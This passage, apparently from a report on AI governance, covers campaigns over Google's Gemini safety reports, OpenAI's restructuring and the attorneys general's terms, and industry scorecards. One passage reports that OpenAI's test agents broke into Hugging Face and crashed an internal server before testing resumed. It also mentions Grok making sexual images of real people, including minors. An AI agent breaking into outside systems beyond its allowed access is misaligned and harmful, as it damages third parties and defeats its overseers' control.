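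Whether the Argon report was late depends on what counts as deployment. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported on 30 September that Google was giving the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The safety report came 13 days later. The parliamentarians' definition excludes those 13 days because the public could not yet use the model. Their definition would count Google's March 2025 release as deployment, but it gives a company that releases a model in stages more time to publish. There is a decent case for allowing this, because people who defend computer systems can use early access to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the model. However, organisations may be relying on a powerful model before outsiders can read how its maker tested it.

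Google has since repeated the pattern. In late October, only cyber defenders could use its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon (Constantin, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, 2026). Google opened it to everyone on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026) and introduced another model, Gemini 4 Neon, eight days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Under a rule of one full report per family, the Argon report would have to serve for these models as well. That would work poorly for Carbon, which topped the rankings on its debut, because a report on an earlier model cannot show what a stronger one can do.

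Google has also become more open about its outside testers, though less evenly. When it launched Gemini 3, the company said that it had given the UK institute early access and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google DeepMind (2025) named the three firms again in December. But Mowshowitz complained that the safety documents for Gemini 3 did not name the testers. He argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release, and say that they had found nothing alarming, even if their detailed reports took longer. A list of names in an announcement is less useful than such statements, because readers can't tell from it which tester found what. The Argon report has a general section on independent testing, and separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

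### Whether the campaign made a difference

PauseAI UK has suggested that its campaign contributed to Google's improvement. It can claim part of the credit at most, because Google published the card, added the mention of outside testers and updated the card again on 27 June, all before the protest. PauseAI had announced the protest in advance, so Google could have rushed out its longer report beforehand. But Google was more likely following its own schedule. It had said in April that the technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available in mid-June.

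Fortune's reporters more plausibly prompted the April model card, which Google published two weeks after they first asked about it. But Google told them at the outset that a card was coming, and nobody outside the company knows when it would have appeared if they had not asked.

The campaign's clearest success was Google's statement of 29 August. In April Google had declined to say whether the UK institute was involved. It confirmed the institute's involvement in a comment on the letter, the day the letter came out, and the letter very likely prompted the answer. But the statement was a sentence to a reporter, and it did not change Google's rules or what the company had published about the model.

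The same-day card for Gemini 3 Pro is harder to credit to the letter, because Google had already launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with a card on 1 August, four weeks before the letter. The bad press in April and the protest both came before that launch, and either may have persuaded Google to publish cards at launch.

New laws would have pushed Google the same way without any campaign. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California passed SB 53 in September, and it took effect in January 2026. (A later section explains these laws.) Google released Gemini 3 Pro between those dates, knowing that the California law would soon require it to publish safety information with new frontier models. That gave it good reason to get its publishing routine in order early. By the time of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, the law alone was reason enough to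 publish promptly.

Rival labs' practices probably mattered more for whether testers were named than for when reports appeared. Other labs set a poor example in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research system weeks late and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. By the autumn there was a better example in GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists that model's outside testers, including the American and British government institutes and a team at Microsoft, and what each one tested. It also reports that the longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks. These details are close to what the parliamentarians had asked Google for, and they show that a lab can publish such information without obvious harm.

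Google DeepMind's agreement with the UK institute dates from 11 December 2025, more than three weeks after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't have caused what Google published in November. But the two sides must have been talking before they signed, and with a partnership about to be announced, Google had little reason to avoid saying that it had given the institute early access. The agreement could also have made later tests easier to arrange.

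The letter asked for the exact dates of each tester's work, an unusual demand that had not appeared in the press or the Seoul text. Google gave no dates when it named its testers for Gemini 3. If it had, the campaign's case that the letter influenced Google would have been much stronger. Google disclosed about as much as its rivals had, which suggests that it was following the industry more than the letter.

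### What remains of the three requests

Google does not appear to have accepted the letter's definition of deployment. It has revised its safety framework twice since August 2025, in September 2025 and April 2026, so it has had opportunities to add a definition. The footnote about Gemini 2.0 Pro suggests that Google still considers the label "experimental" a reason for a model to have no model card.

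Google has also not announced a timetable for its reports. It published cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the day of release, but it has not promised to keep doing so. The closest it had come to a timetable was its "once per model family" rule, which allows long gaps for models released later in a family. California law now requires much of what Google would not promise.

The request for names has been the most successful. Google confirmed the UK institute's role with Gemini 2.5 after the fact, and named the institute and three firms when it launched Gemini 3. It has not promised to do this for every release. Nor has it given the parliamentarians the exact dates they wanted for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would have shown whether the institute got the model before the public did.

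## The open letters on OpenAI's restructuring, 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to change its legal structure, and two American state officials had the power to stop it. They had far more leverage than the five senators had in 2024. OpenAI's critics wrote to the officials in April and to the company in August.

### What OpenAI wanted to change

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". By 2019 donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so the nonprofit created a company that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and any profits above a cap on investors' returns belonged to the nonprofit. The company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

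In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, would take over the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the company and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

Investors wanted OpenAI to restructure. Obsolete's *OpenAI Admitted its Nonprofit Board is About to Have a Lot Less Power* reports that they had balked at the nonprofit's control since its board briefly fired Altman in 2023. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had put in $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

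### Why two attorneys general could stop it

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, their states' chief law officers, both had a say in the restructuring. OpenAI's founders had incorporated it in Delaware, where by law the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is everyone. In California, Rob Bonta's office supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state.

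The December plan would have taken away most of this power. Jennings and Bonta can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, but only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and they seldom have a reason to. According to Obsolete, legal scholars could not find any case in which someone had enforced such a purpose against a Delaware company.

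### The two requests to the officials

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of Californian nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, later named EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued, and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI.

Two weeks later, a second group wrote to both attorneys general under the name Not For Private Gain. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 experts among the signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. The group asked the attorneys general to demand that OpenAI explain how the restructuring would serve its mission, and to stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit kept control.

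The petition treated the nonprofit mainly as an owner of valuable assets, which other charities could put to better use. But Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that control over one of the world's leading AI companies would advance the nonprofit's mission more than any amount of money.

The second letter was also harder for OpenAI to dismiss, because it relied on Altman's own testimony. In May 2023 he had told Congress that features of OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, including control by the nonprofit, capped profits, a mostly independent board, and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The signatories asked why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

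### OpenAI's change of plan and its letter of 15 May

OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and remove its profit caps. Many people hailed the announcement as a victory for public pressure, but SoftBank's finance chief told investors that "nothing has really changed". In a follow-up letter on 12 May, Not For Private Gain objected that the company's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission.

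Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's petition in a 13-page letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which Obsolete obtained and published. They said it was "just not true" that the company planned to convert the nonprofit or remove its control. Their denial was accurate for the May plan, but the coalition had written in April about the December plan and had described it accurately. OpenAI thus gave a substitute answer, defending its new plan against objections to the old one.

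The lawyers did give some useful information. They said the nonprofit would be able to remove the company's directors at any time and for any reason, which had been unclear. They also acknowledged that the directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

Their main argument was that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure, and the rest had made their money conditional on changing it. Without that money, they said, OpenAI would fall behind companies with no charitable mission, such as Google, Meta and Musk's xAI, and those companies would control AGI. This is a good argument for letting OpenAI raise capital but a poor one for removing the nonprofit's control, since OpenAI was by then telling Bonta that it could raise the capital with that control in place.

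The letter was hostile. The lawyers wrote that the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors", and mentioned Musk, who was suing the company, nearly twenty times. In private, OpenAI's representatives were much friendlier, emailing individual members of the coalition to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded the letter and the emails to Obsolete and complained that OpenAI was trying to win over the coalition's members while implying that they worked with Musk.

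### The seven questions of August

On 4 August the two groups published an open letter to OpenAI with The Midas Project, the watchdog nonprofit behind "The OpenAI Files", a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed from a little-known nonprofit into a large business. More than 100 people and organisations signed the letter, according to Encode (2025), an advocacy group whose lawyer Nathan Calvin had helped to write the April letter. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Oliver Hart, and Helen Toner, who had voted to remove Altman while she was on OpenAI's board. Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* puts the eventual number of signatures above 10,000.

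The signatories asked, in effect:

1. Will OpenAI still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of profit?
2. Will the nonprofit keep real control over the company?
3. Do the nonprofit's directors stand to gain financially from the restructuring?
4. Will profits above the investors' caps still go to the nonprofit?
5. Will OpenAI sell AGI commercially if it builds it?
6. Will OpenAI keep to its Charter, in which it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead?
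7. What are the terms of the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary?

These are good questions because lawyers could answer nearly all of them by pointing to a clause in a contract. Most covered issues already raised in the April letter, which asked the attorneys general to protect the mission's priority, the caps, the nonprofit's ownership of AGI and the Charter. In August, however, the critics wanted the public to see the answers. The officials' review was confidential, and Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind* quotes the signatories' complaint that OpenAI was "making a deal on humanity's behalf" without letting anyone see the contract.

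The letter carried no threat beyond publicity, and OpenAI's clearest answers came in October, in documents it negotiated with the officials.

### The subpoenas

Meanwhile, OpenAI was demanding information from its critics. In October, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company, including Encode and The Midas Project, as part of its court battle with Musk. Calvin also received a personal subpoena, as did Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder and only employee.

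Jason Kwon, who had answered the senators in 2024, gave OpenAI's reasons. According to Fortune (2025), he pointed to Encode's decision to support Musk in the lawsuit. The Decoder reports that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Kwon also said OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was funding a group that had taken his side in court, but it asked for much more. Johnston said that OpenAI had in practice demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public The Midas Project had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI didn't need such a list to find out who funded the group. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked about Musk's money, the answer would have been "man I wish". Not For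 Private Gain had told Obsolete in May that it had received no money from Musk or any other competitor.

Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit that gets such a demand has to find a lawyer, and people are less willing to talk to the nonprofit if OpenAI may later read what they said. OpenAI had no comparable obligation to answer the seven questions.

### What the attorneys general obtained

On 27 October OpenAI signed an agreement with Bonta's office, and the next day Jennings announced that she would not object to the restructuring. The terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Critics counted 20 concessions.

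The most important one concerns safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the company's board.

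The next table compares the outcome with the seven questions. It draws on the two states' terms and on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which also used OpenAI's corporate filings.

| Question | Outcome in October 2025 | Did the documents answer it? | Did the critics get what they wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty to the mission | The mission alone counts in safety and security decisions; in others, directors balance it against profit | Yes | Partly |
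| 2. Nonprofit control | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, can remove them, and can block unsafe releases, but no longer manages the business | Mostly; unpublished documents define some of the powers | Partly |
| 3. Directors' financial interests | Most of the company's directors must be independent, as judged by the company's board | Only in general terms | Very little |
| 4. Profit caps | Abolished; the nonprofit holds 26% of the company and may receive more shares later | Yes | No |
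| 5. AGI | The nonprofit has no special right to govern it | Yes, by leaving the right out | No |
| 6. Charter | The company adopts the Charter as its principles | Yes | Mostly |
| 7. Operating agreement | Neither state's terms require OpenAI to publish it | No | No |

Several of the partial successes have weaknesses. OpenAI had told Bonta in May that the nonprofit could remove directors at will. It can, but two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, which lets investors remove directors they consider too committed to the mission. The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may give up. In October 2025, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain doubts that the Charter's promise to stop competing legally binds the company, because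 the Charter is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit will get more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

However, these promises are more enforceable than most that the labs have made. California can take a dispute over the agreement to court. OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before weakening the nonprofit's rights, make its executives available every quarter, and publish a report on its mission at least once a year. It must also give the office the contract that sets out the safety committee's approval rights, but the public has no right to see that contract.

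Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. In September Public Citizen, a consumer group, had urged the officials to reject the plan "categorically", dissolve the nonprofit and transfer its assets to independent charities. The April petition had asked for much the same, but neither official did this.

### What moved OpenAI

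The officials' power explains most of the outcome. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his investigation had lasted a year and a half. The letters of April 2025 therefore did not start either review. Jennings said the change of plan in May followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers, writing to Bonta, also mentioned talks with both offices, along with the board's own deliberation and advice from civic leaders. The lawyers had reason to flatter him, but their account agrees with Jennings's.

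The letters probably influenced what the officials asked for. Not For Private Gain suggested in its 12 May follow-up that the company's certificate of incorporation should put the mission ahead of profit. The October terms do this, but only for safety and security. The April letter had also warned that OpenAI might drop the Charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office later called "one of the key concessions". Both offices had expert advice and might have thought of these terms themselves, but the certificate clause is an unusual detail that critics proposed publicly five months before OpenAI accepted it.

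There is much less evidence that the August letter changed anything. By then the officials had been negotiating for months, and OpenAI did not grant the letter's one clearly new request, which was for the terms of the operating agreement.

Investors pushed in the opposite direction through the conditions they attached to their funding. The critics lost outright on the profit caps and AGI, where investors had the most to gain. A duty to ignore profit in safety decisions could also cost investors money, but only when the directors think a model is too dangerous to release.

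Musk's influence is harder to judge. He sued to block the restructuring, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI called the bid a sham, but the coalition could cite it when asking for a proper valuation. In January, the press had reported that the nonprofit would get a stake worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. When OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, the same share would have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion. So at least $35 billion of the nonprofit's final $130 billion stake came from a larger share rather than OpenAI's growth.

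Musk's offer may have helped bring this about, but Jennings may have too, having hired the investment bank Moelis to check that the nonprofit was treated fairly. Bonta's office did not want Musk as an ally, and in April 2025 it refused his request to sue on the state's behalf. Musk's lawsuit also harmed the other critics, because OpenAI used it to question their motives and as the legal basis for its subpoenas.

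### Disputes over the agreement in 2026

The 2026 trial of Musk's case produced the best public evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but noted that the public does not know when or why the delays happened. The committee existed before the agreement, so both requests may have had nothing to do with the agreement.

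After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Not For Private Gain asked whether the company had considered only the mission when it decided how to test its models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about any of this at the time. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants.

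The agreement also gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the safety committee. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company's compliance, called this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards. OpenAI had to appoint someone by the deadline, but the uproar over Hugging Face may explain why it chose someone as worried about AI risk as Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He added that people should judge AI developers by what outsiders can verify.

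The coalition has kept writing to officials. It asked the SEC to make OpenAI, which plans to sell shares to the public, disclose the risks of being controlled by a nonprofit, as coalition members explained in Fortune (2026). Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say how it defines "safety and security" in the first annual report on the mission, due in the autumn of 2026. It also asked OpenAI to release the document that sets out the committee's authority and to explain how it would carry out the Charter's promise to help a competitor. These requests follow up on the first, second and sixth of the August questions.

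The attorneys general have since used their own powers. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as he announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Jennings's office also served one, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

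On 15 November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asks the court for penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to AI companies that were never nonprofits.

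## Scorecards and questionnaires sent to many companies

The campaigns over Google's safety report and OpenAI's restructuring each pressed one company. Other people have asked many companies the same questions, so that readers can compare the answers and see who did not reply.

The questions have become narrower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Answers Now* (2023) lists seven questions for AI companies, including whether their systems could destroy civilisation and what would make them pause. A company could answer these with an essay, and readers would disagree about whether it had answered them. By July 2025 the institute was asking companies whether their whistleblowing policy was "publicly accessible without login credentials" (*Survey Responses*, 2025). Anyone with a web browser can check the reply to that question, and a scorecard is largely a list of similar questions with a mark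 for each answer.

### How a promise becomes a yes or a no

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, based on their wording, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. As evidence, they used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

In the seventh commitment, companies vaguely "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. Wang and colleagues gave credit for this only if the company explicitly identifies such a team and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

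| Company | What its documents showed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Inflection | Trust and safety assessments before a model's launch, and teams authorised to use a full range of tools against malicious users | 1 |
| Adobe | An AI ethics engineering team set up four years earlier, but no clear evidence of its resources or authority | 0 |
| Amazon | Staff training on fairness and privacy, but nothing about empowering a trust and safety team | 0 |
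| Anthropic | Faster safety work as a key goal of the company, but nothing about empowering a trust and safety team | 0 |

OpenAI also failed, although it and Anthropic had the two highest overall scores. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed the disagreements partly to vague commitments. Someone still has to decide what "empowering" means, but because the criteria are published, a company or a reader can see the decision and dispute it.

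### What the White House scores measure

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The average was highest for marking AI-made sound and images (92%) and lowest for protecting model weights (17%).

Both figures are less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking to companies that make no audio or image models, such as Anthropic. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%. The average for model weights depends on Palantir's score, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its summary lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero, but its detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.

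A zero means only a lack of public evidence, so neither average shows that the companies guard their weights badly. But for each of the three indicators for this commitment, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have said more without much risk to security.

A zero is more damaging under the sixth commitment, because there the companies promised to publish. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI passed the indicator for reporting safety evaluations. This doesn't prove that the other eleven broke the commitment, since companies had to report only on new models powerful enough to be covered.

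The scores cannot show whether signing changed anything, because there are none from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed. The researchers' automated search also covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", so a company could earn a point for something it did months before it signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

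On the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* directly asked the first seven signatories how they had met each one, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found more evidence of technical measures, such as red-teaming, than of information sharing or public reporting. Wang and colleagues say their own findings largely agree.

### Two requests from governments

In the autumn of 2023, before it hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government similarly asked leading labs to publish their safety policies under nine headings, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and security for model weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs just before the summit. The government had no legal power to make them answer, but a company attending the summit would have been embarrassed to arrive without a policy.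 Because the companies all used the same headings, academics could score the policies against the government's list of good practices.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 set a firmer test, because each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the sixteen original signatories, so at most ten of the sixteen met the deadline. The six signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai.

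The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, confirms that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework more than a year after one was due. The only consequence for either company was low marks.

This promise was unusually easy to check because it specified a document and a date. The count doesn't measure how good the frameworks are or whether the companies follow them.

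### Stanford's transparency index

Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford first published in October 2023. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. The index measures openness in general, so a company can score well on it and still have poor safety practices.

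For the first edition, the researchers gathered the evidence themselves, and ten companies averaged 37 out of 100. For the second, in May 2024, they asked 19 companies to submit reports on themselves. Fourteen did, and they averaged 58. These companies each disclosed new information on about 17 indicators, on average. Because the researchers could compare each report with what the company had already made public, this is the best evidence from any of these exercises that a scorecard can get companies to disclose more. However, the companies with the most to hide were probably the most likely to decline.

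In the third edition, in December 2025, the average score fell to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall can't all be attributed to growing secrecy. The first two editions are easier to compare because they used the same 100 indicators, although they did not cover the same set of companies.

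### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute gives AI companies letter grades specifically for safety. IEEE Spectrum reported that in the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and five other companies got a D+ or worse. For the fourth edition, in July 2026, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades and did not assign fixed weights to the indicators.

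Three of seven companies answered the survey in July 2025, five of eight that December, and five of nine in 2026.

| Company | Answered in winter 2025 | Grade | Answered in summer 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | Yes | C |
| Meta | No | D | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | Yes | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | No | D- |
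| xAI | Yes | D | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D | No | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | – | No | F |

Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took the winter response as a sign that the industry was taking the index more seriously. Four of the five American companies had replied, all except Meta. In 2026 the count was again four of five, but this time Meta replied and xAI did not.

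Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI's summer score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 that earns a C+, and the institute still calls it a C+ in one place in its text. The institute also kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on serious safety incidents and military use. Both new indicators belong to the "current harms" area, where xAI got an F and reviewers criticised it over sexual images that its chatbot Grok had made of real people, including minors. xAI's overall grade may have fallen because of its conduct, the new indicators, its silence or some mixture of these. The institute also reworded two survey questions to find out whether outside testers had financial or other ties to the company, and one new expert joined the panel.

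The institute campaigns as well as scoring companies, and this affects what it counts. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute had promoted, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably oppose that ban and still manage its own risks well. These are two of 37 indicators, and the outside experts can ignore them, but a company that dislikes its grade will point to them first.

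### Questions for labs and AI Lab Watch

One person can also run a scorecard. In the spring of 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored labs on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks, without funding or an organisation behind it. In a companion post, "Questions for labs", Stein-Perlman listed questions whose answers were not public. Stein-Perlman asked whether Anthropic considered itself bound by anything it had said about releasing models, beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy, whether there was any level of risk at which Meta would stop releasing its model weights, and whether each lab could promise that it did not use non-disparagement agreements.

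Stein-Perlman had sent questions to several labs a week earlier. One person replied, in a personal capacity, and answered none of them. The last question proved well chosen within weeks, when Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements.

The silence is weak evidence of secrecy, though. Stein-Perlman said he had not tried hard to get answers and had not expected any. One reader said it would be a terrible idea to give a written answer about what Anthropic owes its investors without consulting lawyers, and a week is little time to do that. After the post appeared, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic sent corrections and explained some of the company's policies. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48 but said most of his questions for the company remained. No other lab had sent substantive corrections.

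When another reader proposed adding questions about the labs' lobbying, the writer replied, "I'm not sure what the theory of change for listing such questions is," meaning that it was unclear how a list would lead anyone to act differently. The writer later called part of this reply misleading and agreed that labs should say more in public about the regulation they want. But the doubt applies to the whole exercise, because Stein-Perlman could not withhold anything the labs needed, and few people outside a small community would have noticed which questions went unanswered. One critic of the website thought its criteria were too idiosyncratic to put social pressure on companies.

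Stein-Perlman published a new scorecard in May 2025, along with a second site on how companies assess risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated the second site on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch on 15 September. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's record of the labs' safety research, but has to add later research itself.

### A request for one document

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025), a non-profit that supports people who want to report risks from inside AI companies, asked for much less. In July 2025 it called on the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which tell staff how to report wrongdoing and how the company will protect those who do. More than 35 people and organisations signed the call. AIWI argued that these policies contain no trade secrets and that companies in other industries, such as Heineken, already publish theirs.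 Many of the current and former AI lab employees it interviewed did not know or understand their company's policy.

| Company | Public by July 2025 | Public by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three-page policy, published October 2024 | Thirteen-page revision, January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Fragments | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy only, December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | The same, and survey answers |
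| Meta | Fragments, including a harassment policy | The same, and survey answers |
| xAI | Survey answers | Survey answers |
| Mistral | No policy | A statement that it has one |

After the campaign began, one of the five companies that had not published a policy published part of one. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomes Anthropic as the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The claim about regulators is doubtful, because California's SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers, was about to take effect. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, the European Union's code of practice, which also covers whistleblowers, had applied to its signatories since August.

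These rules better explain why a company would improve its policy than why it would publish one. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel and regular notices to staff, and a company can provide both without publishing its policy. The campaign may therefore have influenced Anthropic's decision to publish. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for publication, and Anthropic told the institute before December that it planned to share more, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

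OpenAI had published its first policy nine months before the campaign, after the scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI reviewed that policy and sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the revised policy at least partly addresses eight of them. For instance, OpenAI now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. But OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, and the new version explicitly refers to SB 53.

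Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI's founder would not name the company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish.

Google, Meta and xAI have nevertheless disclosed a good deal about their whistleblowing policies by answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, which has sixteen questions on the subject and whose answers the institute publishes. The questionnaire produced more disclosure than a request for the document did. Companies may find it easier to describe a policy than to release it, since a description can leave out awkward clauses. Readers cannot check these answers against the policies themselves.

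### The risk of better paperwork

A company can raise many of these scores just by publishing a statement. Adobe could raise its trust and safety score from 0 to 1 by publishing a paragraph about its team's authority, even if the team gained none. Wang and colleagues also found that companies gave themselves credit too easily. For example, Salesforce cited a program that rewards people for finding security flaws as evidence that it was meeting its commitments, but did not say that the program covered its AI systems.

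A company's score can rise a lot without any visible change in its conduct, as Meta's did for its whistleblowing policy. In its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*, the Future of Life Institute marks each policy out of ten on 29 points, and gives zero wherever it has no information. Meta averaged 2.2 in the 2025 edition and 4.7 in the 2026 edition, after it answered the survey for the first time. The 2026 edition also criticises Meta for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and for other cases of suppressing dissent. The reviewers found that conduct at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match those companies' policies either.

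An unpublished policy can also score higher than a published one. Google's unpublished policy scored 5.6 out of ten in 2026, nearly the best among AI labs and slightly more than OpenAI's published one (5.4). Yet AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a Dutch study of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in which Google ranked in the bottom three. The two studies used different evidence and compared Google with different companies, so both may be right.

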